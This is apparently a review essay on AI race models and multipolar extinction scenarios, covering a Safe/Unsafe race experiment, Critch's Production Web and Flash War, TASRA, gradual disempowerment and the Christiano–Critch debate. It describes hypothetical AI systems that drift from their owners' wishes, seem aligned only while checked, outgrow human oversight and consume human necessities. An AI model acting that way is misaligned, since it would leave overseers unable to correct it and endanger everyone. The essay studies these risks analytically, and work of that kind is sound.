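Firms in these models calculate perfectly, but Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a simpler race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two players, each representing a company, choose Safe or Unsafe in every round without knowing what the other will choose. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each player earns 1 unit in a round if both choose Safe and 2 if both choose Unsafe. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

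Whoever has taken the most steps at the end wins 100 units, and tied players get 50 each. Only players who win or tie risk a setback, which makes them lose everything. The probability of a setback is a maximum risk *p* multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe.

Consider only players who always choose Safe and players who always choose Unsafe. Over nine rounds, the expected payoffs are:

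- 50 + 9 = 59 each if both are Safe
- (1 − *p*)(50 + 18) = 68(1 − *p*) each if both are Unsafe
- (1 − *p*)(100 + 21.6) = 121.6(1 − *p*) for an Unsafe player against a Safe one
- 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 for a Safe player against an Unsafe one

Both playing Safe is an equilibrium if 59 is at least 121.6(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be about 0.515 or more. Both playing Unsafe is an equilibrium if 68(1 − *p*) is at least 5.4, which holds up to about 0.921. There is one more number to find. Two Safe players do better than two Unsafe players when 59 exceeds 68(1 − *p*), so when *p* is above about 0.132. Depending on the maximum risk, the same rules thus produce four different situations:

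| Maximum risk | Equilibrium | Better for both players | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.2% | Both Unsafe | Both Unsafe | No dilemma |
| 13.2% to 51.5% | Both Unsafe | Both Safe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both Safe or both Unsafe | Both Safe | Stag hunt |
| Above 92.1% | Both Safe | Both Safe | No dilemma |

These thresholds depend on the players having only two strategies. A player can choose Unsafe once and Safe from then on, and beat an opponent who always plays Safe by half a step with very little risk. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the opponent's last move, always playing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they tested. At 90% risk, the equilibrium strategy was to start with Safe and then copy the opponent. A player who does this against an opponent who always plays Unsafe stays half a step behind, and so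 loses the prize but avoids the setback.

### What the players did

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. The main analysis excludes the first round of each game and covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%.

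Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe significantly more often than players in the other groups.

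In the table, 60% and 90% both fall in the stag hunt range, where a player's best choice depends on what they expect the opponent to do. This may be one reason the two look alike. Still, the players were far from the equilibria. At 10%, where Unsafe is better for both players, they chose Safe more than a third of the time.

The opponent's previous move did predict an Unsafe choice. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This effect was not among the predictions, but it appeared in every version that included the opponent's move, and it matches how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

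The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind seemed more likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both had played Safe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (*p* = 0.048, against 0.113 without them). A simpler analysis showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

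The experiment does not show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. The prize was worth £2, and the players were not running companies. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did.

In this game, a setback wipes out the earnings of only the player who took the risks, though a cautious opponent can still lose the race. An AI catastrophe could also harm cautious developers, which is the biggest difference between the two.

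### Racing toward an expected loss

A developer that holds back may get no protection from a disaster that would strike everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) builds a model on this point. An earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, was called "The Suicide Region", Tan's name for conditions in which developers deploy an AI even though they expect to lose by it.

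Suppose a successful AI is worth 100 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side, deploying costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each side loses 300. The side that deploys first expects 50 − 150 − 10 = −110. The side that waits expects −150, because it faces the same risk with no chance of gaining the 100. Deploying is therefore better by 40. Raising each side's loss to 3,000 gives neither side more reason to wait, because it lowers both expected values by 1,350 and leaves the difference at 40.

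Fear of an AI disaster can give developers a reason to hurry. Suppose two developers each believe that their own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and their rival's only 40%. To each of them, building it first seems to reduce the risk for everyone. The worse the disaster would be, the more that reduction matters, so both will speed up.

This result depends on how the rival responds when one side waits. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy regardless. If waiting led the rival to wait too, neither would deploy for now and each would get 0, far better than −110. In Abraham and colleagues' model, countries choose before the race begins, and a high enough risk makes cooperation stable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are already developing AI, but each can see and respond to the other's progress, and a greater hazard makes them more willing to slow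 down. So fear of a shared disaster restrains developers only if they believe their restraint will affect what others do.

### Why the models disagree about transparency

Knowing more about rivals usually makes disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model, while secrecy makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's. The results differ mostly because developers can use the information differently. Armstrong and colleagues' teams act once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to work out how much safety they must give up to win. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep acting, so they can use the same knowledge to notice that a rival has sped up and respond, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up.

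The models also differ in what the players can agree to. Players in the one-shot model can't make promises, so they can't use information to verify them. Under a pact, information about who is ahead would have different effects from information about who is complying. An outside evaluator might confirm that each company is staying within an agreed pace without revealing exactly how far ahead or behind the others are. The two kinds of information can't be fully separated, because a company that knows where its rival started and how fast it is moving can estimate the rival's current position.

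The experiment offers some evidence for both sides. Each player could see the opponent's last move, progress and accumulated risk. Players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent did, which could deter a rival from cheating. But the same habit can lead both players to keep choosing Unsafe after one of them does it once. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend transparency and monitoring, but their experiment did not vary what players could see.

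The repeated model seems to fit AI developers better if they can observe and respond to each other over months or years and would rather pace themselves than race. If they prefer to race, there is no restraint for transparency to help enforce. Near the end of a race, when one more step might decide the outcome permanently, there may be no later round in which to respond, so the one-shot model becomes more realistic.

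### Where the disaster comes from

These models assume that winning is worth a great deal. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question this assumption for states. They model the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and argue that its payoffs are wrong, because racing adds to dangers that the winner would share and the first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others. They add that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. They grant that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but do not think any country has such an opponent.

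The models also assume that safety work can continue while developers slow down. Fudenberg and Koh, for example, fix the speed of the safety threshold in advance, so a pause in their model always gives safety work a chance to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that supporters of racing argue researchers need more capable systems to study and to help with the research. If they are right, a slowdown would hold back safety work too.

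In most of these models, the catastrophe comes from an unsafe system. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI disaster becomes more likely as the winning team takes fewer precautions. Tan's disaster is explicitly a failure of alignment. Fudenberg and Koh's model also allows for misuse, since institutions that are unprepared for a new capability could fail to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include a takeover by misaligned AI among the dangers that racing makes worse, along with misuse, preventive war and a gradual transfer of power to systems that each do what their users want.

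The formal models don't include that last possibility. If the winner's AI were certain to be safe, Armstrong and colleagues' race would end with a successful AI whoever won, and the risk of ruin in Tan's model would be zero. In these models, the race explains only why somebody builds an unsafe system and releases it too early.

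## Critch's stories of extinction without a culprit

In most of the race models, disaster comes from a single unsafe system. Andrew Critch has argued since 2020 that humanity could also die out through the combined activity of many AI systems and the people who use them, with no single company, government or machine to blame.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, laid the groundwork by describing the use of AI as delegation, in which people hand tasks to machines. They distinguish four kinds of delegation by how many people and how many AI systems take part:

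| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One person or institution** | Single-single: a shopkeeper has one program order her stock | Single-multi: she has one program order stock and another set prices |
| **Several people or institutions** | Multi-single: a town council shares one program that drafts its budget | Multi-multi: rival shops and suppliers each have programs that bargain with each other |

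An institution counts as one person here if its members agree well enough for an AI system to treat them as one.

Most technical research on AI safety up to then had dealt with one person and one system, and Critch and Krueger did not expect this to last. Once a powerful system exists, outsiders will want to own it or share control of it. Its creators may disagree over how to use it, especially if they never expected it to work so well. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that see what it can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis. It would be wrong if the first system gave its owner enough power to stop everybody else, as Alexander hopes his Gardener would.

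Societies have coped both well and badly with new technologies that many parties control. In 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered damage to the ozone layer, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the chemicals responsible. In the First World War, by contrast, generals had not adapted their tactics to weapons such as the machine gun, and soldiers died in unprecedented numbers. Critch and Krueger do not predict which example AI will resemble. They think researchers should work on multi-multi delegation in advance, because a society that already needs the answers may be too unstable to find them.

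### A process that runs whoever takes part

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, describes what could go wrong. A RAAP is a process that involves many agents and tends to run its course no matter which of them carry out the steps.

Critch's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people may lead at different times, and whoever is in front picks the way. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to pull that friend out of the group.

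Critch suspects that some routes to extinction have the same property. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company might not be enough to stop them, and might even be harder than changing how society is organized. He does not think all such processes are bad, and he endorses a proposal for regulators to compete at finding ways to control AI. But he focuses his post on the problem because he reasons that bad things can happen whether or not anyone knows how to prevent them.

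Unlike the walkers, who all want to reach the restaurant, the people in the AI stories want each step but not where the steps lead them.

### The Production Web

The main story, the Production Web, begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct staff without a manager's help and even settle some disputes.

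Companies that automate their decisions pull ahead, and the rest have to follow. Software replaces managers in nearly every industry, and sometimes the chief executive too.

The most automated companies then begin to trade mainly with each other. They work in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, and they buy from manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep operating without input from outside companies. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, goods are very cheap and most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

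A made-up supply chain shows why automated companies would prefer automated partners. Ten firms have to approve a deal one after another, and a human manager takes a day where software takes a minute. With ten human managers, the deal takes ten days, and automating one firm saves about a tenth of that. Once nine firms have automated, the deal takes a day and nine minutes, and automating the last firm cuts it to ten minutes. As more firms automate, each remaining human manager accounts for a larger share of the total delay.

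Regulators fall behind at this stage. Banks with human staff are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors. Courts can't help much, because American antitrust law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers have never had so many cheap goods. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or only keeping them quiet.

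By the time people are sure something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and supply most of what people need to live. The companies no longer have to please anyone, and they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive.

The ending relies on an argument from ARCHES about how fragile humans are. People need a narrow range of temperatures, breathable air, clean water and complicated food, while engineers can build machines that work under the sea or on Mars. An economy that changed the planet without regard for people could therefore kill them as a side effect. But Critch also has to explain why the companies disregard people. He says their real objectives are opaque sets of parameters left over from the early management software, which turn out to be misaligned with human survival. Critics such as Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Vanessa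 Kosoy have therefore replied that such stories are about failures of alignment.

### Three versions with one ending

Critch tells the story again with different agents carrying out the steps:

| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First jobs to go** | Management | Engineering | Management |
| **Banks** | Companies abandon them for digital currencies | As in 1a | Some automate and keep the companies' business |
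| **Governments** | Cannot follow what companies are doing | As in 1a | Demand detailed reports, but countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind |
| **Ending** | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

In a fourth version, software agents that run their own businesses come close to the same outcome in about a year, and win people over by giving them free solar-powered houses.

Critch retells the story to show that the outcome does not depend on any one company or profession. If nobody invents the management assistant, engineers can start the process with a coding assistant. If the banks survive, automated banks handle the money. Every version involves competition to produce more and faster.

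Critch chose all the endings himself, so the versions illustrate his claim but don't test it. They change who acts and in what order, but in each the automated companies win and the governments fail. A story in which regulators kept up might end differently.

Version 1c comes closest to explaining why regulators would fail. Countries with loose rules attract the automated companies and boom, which pressures other countries to loosen theirs. This is a race to the bottom among governments, and Ricón's evidence on such races was mixed. Critch mentions policy research showing that races to the top have also happened, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries.

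### Control loops

When a process keeps going despite interference, Critch suspects a control loop is behind it. For example, if someone opens a window and the room cools, a thermostat turns on the heating and brings the temperature back up, no matter who opened the window.

Competition could affect the speed of production in a similar way. A company that keeps its slow human managers loses customers to faster companies, and eventually closes or automates. A forecaster can therefore predict that machines will replace people without knowing whose jobs will go first. For the same reason, anyone who wants to change the outcome should look at the competitive loop.

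The strength of this loop depends on how much customers care about speed and price. Mowshowitz's observation that real competition is imperfect applies here too, since a company with loyal customers or a local monopoly can stay slow for years.

Critch says that if the story came true, people could explain it in two ways. An agent-focused explanation would be that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being mainly responsible. An agent-agnostic explanation would be that competitive pressure caused people to lose control of the world and then die out. He thinks these explanations are compatible, just as chemical and biological descriptions of the human body are.

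A remedy focused on the agents would try to give every one of them a strong preference against marginalizing or killing people. A remedy focused on the process would try to lower competitive pressure to a tolerable level and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch admits that nobody has yet worked out what level would be tolerable. He considers both remedies valuable and arguably necessary, so his post is not an argument against alignment research, although some readers may take it that way.

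### The Flash War

In another of Critch's stories, the Flash War, two hostile countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons. In one version, both set their systems to retaliate automatically with everything they have. In the other, people watch the screens, under public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack. Either way, one country's system malfunctions and everybody dies. Adding people makes no difference because they are ordered to do what the machine would have done.

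A false alarm can destroy the world only because both countries have chosen to deter threats with threats. Critch notes that the governance researchers Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe might call this a structural risk, meaning one that comes from the situation the countries are in. One could also call the outcome an accident, and Critch agrees that more reliable detectors would make it less likely.

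Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance of a false alarm every year, and any false alarm starts the war. The chance of war within 30 years is then about 45%. Making the detectors ten times more reliable would lower that to about 6%. An agreement to wait and check would have the same effect if it caught nine out of ten false alarms. Doing both would lower the chance of war to about 0.6%.

### Sorting disasters by who is accountable

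Two years later, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell included these cases in a general classification of the harms that AI could do to whole societies. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, sort these harms into six types by who is accountable and whether they meant it. They first ask whether some unified group, such as a company or a government, is mainly accountable for creating the technology. If not, the harm is Type 1, "diffusion of responsibility". The other five types have identifiable creators, who range from people surprised by how widely others use their product to states that build weapons.

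The flash crash of 2010 is their real example of Type 1. It took more than a trillion dollars off the value of US stocks within minutes, but people stepped in and reversed the damage.

They also imagine a program that predicts whether a person will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants who resemble past offenders, and some of those applicants cannot find work and steal to get by. The police use the same program to decide whom to investigate. The resulting arrests seem to confirm the predictions. Each employer and police officer has a reason for using the program, and together they produce some of the crime it predicts.

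Critch and Russell's retelling of the Production Web makes the failure to coordinate more explicit. People have to agree on when and how to shut the companies down. At best they succeed and live through decades of economic disruption, possibly with famine. At worst they fight a war against the automated companies, or die before they can organize a defence. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the companies to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees.

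Their remedies are correspondingly large. Governments would regulate algorithms as they now regulate food and drugs, and at least one institution would monitor computing worldwide and check that people could still shut down or redirect the automated economy. Researchers would also need to develop a new technical discipline so that regulators know what to look for.

But classifying a disaster as Type 1 doesn't settle whether it differs in kind from misalignment. TASRA classifies disasters by who made the technology and what they intended, so misaligned and perfectly obedient systems can fall under the same type. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that TASRA also doesn't consider how many people, if any, help to cause the catastrophe.

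### Obedient machines and willing owners

*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024) describes a path to extinction in which the machines could be obedient. Critch calls it "industrial dehumanization", and he thought it a more likely cause of extinction than an early loss of control over AGI. In this scenario, the economy gradually shifts from industries that serve people, such as health care, farming and education, to industries that machines need, such as mining, construction and freight. Once the machine industries can sustain themselves, people die from pollution, lack of resources or war.

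Obedient AI systems would not prevent this if enough owners gave the wrong orders. Critch calls the acceptance of machines as a species that will replace humanity "successionism." Some successionists think humanity deserves to go, some see AI systems as its children, and others care more about their own goals. He expects between 1% and 10% of people to tolerate the change and gain power from it until machines replace them as well. His evidence is a personal impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps 10%, are already comfortable with human extinction.

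This version is harder to dismiss as an alignment failure, because each machine can do exactly what its owner wants. But a minority of people knowingly take part, so the story again has something close to a culprit. It is also no longer purely a coordination failure, because if some owners accept the outcome, the harm to everyone else is an externality.

Critch proposes building up businesses that depend on living customers, because such businesses have a commercial reason to lobby for policies that keep people alive. He has co-founded one such company, which uses AI to help patients collect their medical records and research health questions. He prefers health care partly because a country is less likely to feel threatened by a rival's better hospitals than by its better weapons or propaganda.

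On LessWrong, readers of the post, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, doubted that this would work. One asked how people could protect such industries without economic, political or military power. Critch replied that, almost by definition, people must keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that health care is one place where they have it. His reply did not explain how people would keep that power. Another reader thought machines would multiply so fast that any industry serving only people would soon be too small to matter.

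A more hopeful objection was that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. They might fail to act because they disagree about whether it is coming or how to prevent it. If so, AI tools that help people work out what is true could be more useful than a new hospital business.

### Why institutions look after people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the best-developed version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved slowly and no system ever tried to seize power. This could happen without misaligned machines or owners who welcome extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this gradual loss of influence as a separate danger from a takeover by misaligned AI, and say that rejecting one gives little reason to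 reject the other.

People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions need people to function. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers. It is easy to overlook how much this dependence protects people, because nobody has ever lived in a society whose institutions could do without them.

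In the economy, the protection comes from work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and for more than a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People can buy coffee because they earn money, which gives companies a reason to grow and deliver it. If AI does the work, that money stops going to workers, and companies have less reason to make what workers want.

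Several pressures push in this direction. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to firms that do not. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Workers also have less reason to train for a job that a machine may soon do, so human skills can decline before the machine arrives. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before machines can do everything. A long period of wage growth would therefore be poor evidence that people were safe.

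People might stay comfortable for a long time on shares or a basic income while their portion of the economy shrank. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer afford what they need to live. This can happen in a rich economy because the supply of some resources, such as land, does not grow. Suppose total income rises twentyfold while human income only doubles, and people and AI-run businesses spend the same share of their income on land. People could then buy only a tenth as much land as before, despite having twice as much money. Unless farms produced far more food per acre, many people could go hungry.

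### Culture and the state

Culture has depended on people to believe ideas and pass them on. A belief that ruins its community therefore tends to disappear with that community, which limits the harm it can do. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit would no longer hold if AI systems wrote, selected and repeated most of what people read.

Their small early example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. What users and journalists wrote about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This is some evidence that a pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily. But people found Sydney fascinating and did much of the spreading, so the case is still far from a culture that no longer needs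 people.

Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as police and soldiers. Police and soldiers can refuse an order, or stand aside while a crowd overthrows the government. Automated forces might do neither, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew. Countries that live on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Their governments need citizens' taxes less, which makes them less answerable to the public. But they still have to keep their human soldiers loyal, so they are at best a partial guide to a state that needs almost no one for taxes or force.

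### How one loss leads to another

These institutions might keep each other in check. If workers lost their wages, for example, voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for food and rent, and the government, no longer dependent on their taxes, would have less reason to listen to them. Similarly, a government that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain new power over what they could say and read.

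Influence between institutions can also work against people directly. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes to smoking, and AI companies could do the same with much larger profits. The incentives to replace people are similar in business, culture and government, so all three may weaken together.

The argument is more convincing about workers than about humanity as a whole. AI profits would belong to somebody, and in Hanson's model, people who own capital can prosper when wages collapse. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI systems would work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for their owners to supervise them effectively, and that owners who supervised closely would be at a competitive disadvantage. Their claim about how far an owner can trust an obedient system is where they differ most from people who expect alignment to be enough.

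They admit that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring it first, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also suggest limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and studying how to align whole societies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents. It places much of the work of prevention outside AI development, and recommends managing how AI enters society and making sure that people can still meet their basic needs.

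### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he complains that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to fight back.

His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Hollywood writers' strike that won protective rules on AI. The workers at risk now are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. He imagines a political conflict between people who make their living from the AI industry and people who have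 lost their livelihoods to it.

Resistance could begin well before machines can replace everyone, because a forecast about AI might frighten people into preventing what it predicts. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change triggered by the mere expectation of very powerful AI and strong enough to redirect AI's development. The calls AI developers made in September 2026 to slow down could be a mild example, though so far they have changed the pace only a little.

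He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has strong labour protection, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States relies mostly on voluntary measures. AI is therefore likely to spread through the three economies at different speeds and with different results.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues can point out that they do discuss restraints. They raise the objection about checks and balances themselves, and ask whether people would notice what was happening and stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to win over politicians and the public, and that automated security forces could put down any remaining resistance. Jedlička acknowledges the point about security forces but thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat open conflict only in passing.

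The historical examples can also support the defender. The Luddites did not stop the power loom, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The defender can also reply that uneven adoption may put pressure on a cautious country to catch up with a reckless one, as in version 1c of the Production Web. That reply works only if the reckless country gains a large advantage, which nobody has yet shown.

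Conflict would not necessarily protect people. Critch and Russell's retelling of the Production Web already includes a possible war between humanity and the automated companies. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades, and that a gradual scenario could continue for a long time before unrest broke out. His criticism therefore weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than the prediction that people could lose power.

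Much may depend on which jobs AI takes first. If millions of office workers lose their jobs while armies and police forces are still human, the workers can strike, protest and vote with the same leverage that earlier movements had. Governments may no longer need to listen to them if security forces are automated first. Critch's versions 1a and 1b end the same way whether AI replaces managers or engineers first, but it is much less clear that the order makes no difference between soldiers and office workers.

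## The reply that these are failures of alignment

In Critch's Production Web scenario, companies start out working for their shareholders and end up using the oxygen their shareholders need to breathe. In the comments on his 2021 post, several alignment researchers asked how this could happen if the software in charge did what its owners wanted. They agreed that competition could make an AI catastrophe more likely, but did not think Critch had described one that involved no misalignment.

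Vanessa Kosoy thought the management assistants were misaligned in the ordinary sense, because they did not serve their own users. Critch asked whether she was inferring this from a particular decision or only from the bad ending, and offered to explain how a well-aligned system might make any decision she named. Kosoy accepted that AI systems working for different people could harm everyone by competing, and that aligned systems might have to compete with unaligned ones, but she could not find either problem in the stories.

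Paul Christiano went through the Production Web step by step and asked when a company loyal to its shareholders would begin to use its resources against them. Like the companies in the scenario, a loyal company would automate its work, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, and none of this harms the shareholders. Competition may force the company to invest heavily, but it does not determine what the owners eventually do with the returns.

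The ending of Critch's scenario puzzled Christiano most. The machines still build factories and supply electricity, so he expected a loyal automated chief executive to work just as hard to secure food and oxygen if they were running out. It would also have warned the board long before, since nobody wants the outcome. He saw two possible explanations. Either the chief executives are no longer aligned by then, or they would like to help people but would lose too much by doing so. In the second case, Critch needed to say what they would lose by continuing to answer to shareholders.

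Another reader doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now, because a higher share price can leave a shareholder worse off. Suppose a woman owns a millionth of a company that makes an extra $10 million by polluting her town. Her shares gain about $10, and her medical bills rise by $500. A chief executive told to raise the share price has followed its instructions and harmed her. This is a problem with using the share price as a goal, but it also supports Christiano, who used "alignment" to mean that a system does what its owners want.

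### Why the boards stop checking

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that is well but not perfectly aligned, and that meets its board regularly to correct any drift. The meetings slow the company down, and it starts to fall behind its rivals. The board then tells the system to act without the meetings, even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely.

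Every board wishes the others would stop giving up control, but none manages to arrange it. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one obstacle. Each time a board gives up a little more control, the companies become less aligned with what people want. On this account, the catastrophe comes from the boards' failure to bargain.

Critch added that treating "almost aligned" as "aligned" is dangerous, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That would be the chance of survival if a company made a million independent decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being fatal. The calculation is much less worrying if people can notice and reverse bad decisions.

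Christiano was not persuaded that the system in this example was well aligned. He considered it a standard case of misalignment if a system keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check and understands that its other actions will get its owners killed. He thought companies would get systems like this if they made no progress on alignment and deployed existing methods. He did agree that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining.

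### Misalignment or a failed bargain?

A small game can separate the two problems. Suppose two companies hold regular check-ins with their automated chief executives. A company that drops the check-ins gains 10 if its rival keeps them, and the rival loses 10. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage. Dropping them also subtracts *m* from a company's payoff, where *m* is the harm its own software does to it when nobody is checking.

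If *m* is 4, each company does better by dropping the check-ins, whatever its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 0 if the rival keeps them, and −4 instead of −10 if the rival drops them. Both companies therefore drop them and lose 4 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had kept them. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and a binding agreement would solve it.

But the result depends on *m*. If the software served its owners just as well without supervision, *m* would be 0, and both companies could drop the check-ins without harm. So in Critch's example, competition leads the boards to stop supervising the software, which is dangerous because the software is misaligned. Fixing either problem would prevent the loss, at least while the check-ins worked. Rohin Shah, who writes a newsletter on alignment research, likewise thought both failures made the story plausible.

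The game also implies that partial progress in alignment can leave both companies worse off. If *m* is 12, both keep the check-ins, because they would lose more than they gained by running the software unsupervised. If researchers then reduce *m* to 4, the software becomes just safe enough that both companies drop the check-ins, and each ends up worse off than before. Further improvement would remove the remaining harm, but people might not survive long enough to make it.

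This fits Critch's view that companies deploy new technology once it is reliable enough to benefit them, which may be much less reliable than humanity needs. The number *m* also leaves out any harm to everyone else, so an agreement that suits the boards may still leave the public in danger.

Christiano and Critch drew different conclusions about what researchers should do. Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, had promoted work on systems with many users and many AI agents. He expected large technology companies to work hard to make their systems do what the companies want, so he thought an additional researcher could contribute more by studying how companies and countries might bargain. He said he would change his mind if those companies stopped trying.

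Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet, and that fields are hard to expand quickly once a problem becomes urgent. He also doubted that companies would do enough on their own, because many customers would be reasonably happy with systems like the ones in Critch's story. If a system appears to do a good job and passes its audits, its owner has little commercial reason to look further. This argument seems stronger than the first two because it would still apply after companies began to spend heavily on alignment.

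### Oversight that works for a while

A reader suggested that the two men might disagree about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned and the board gave up a safeguard that required little work. If correcting the system takes a large part of the effort that training it took, the board never had much control over it.

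The same reader asked whether people could live indefinitely with imperfect systems by watching them closely. The systems would honestly pursue some measure of profit or approval that didn't quite match what people wanted, and good institutions and lower competitive pressure would keep the damage small.

Christiano described how this could go wrong in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, published about a week after Critch's post. "Outer" alignment concerns whether the goal people train a system to pursue is the one they want. In the story, people train AI systems to produce results that look good to them. When some results turn out to be bad, they notice and improve their monitoring. This works for a while, but the systems become too complicated for people to judge, and the oversight eventually fails.

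If Christiano is right, agreements to keep checking would only delay the disaster, unless people used the delay to improve the systems or get better at judging them. Critch could answer that alignment researchers need that delay. Neither story can show how long the oversight would last.

### How much does it cost to serve people?

Critch also expected trouble because he thought companies that aim only to acquire more resources tend to beat companies with other goals, such as people having good relationships with their children. Companies that spend resources on those goals have less to invest.

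Christiano accepted this but thought it would happen "very, very slowly". He estimated that a person who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

The estimate is easy to check. Suppose everyone earns the same return on their wealth and reinvests a fixed fraction of it, *s* for the person and *S* on average. With continuous compounding, the person's wealth grows at a rate proportional to *s*, and the economy at a rate proportional to *S*. When the economy has grown by a factor of *G*, the person's wealth has grown by *G*^(*s*/*S*), so their share has changed by a factor of

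*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1).

With *s* = 0.95, *S* = 0.99 and *G* = 10,000, the exponent is about −0.04 and the result is 0.69. The person has lost a little less than a third of their share, not half. Christiano's own argument is therefore somewhat stronger than he made it. But the loss grows quickly as the saving rate falls:

| Saving rate | Part of original share left | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
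| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 91.5% | 50% | 5,000-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,070-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The last row is close to today's global saving rate, which Christiano put at 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would lose nearly all their influence, though they would be ten times richer.

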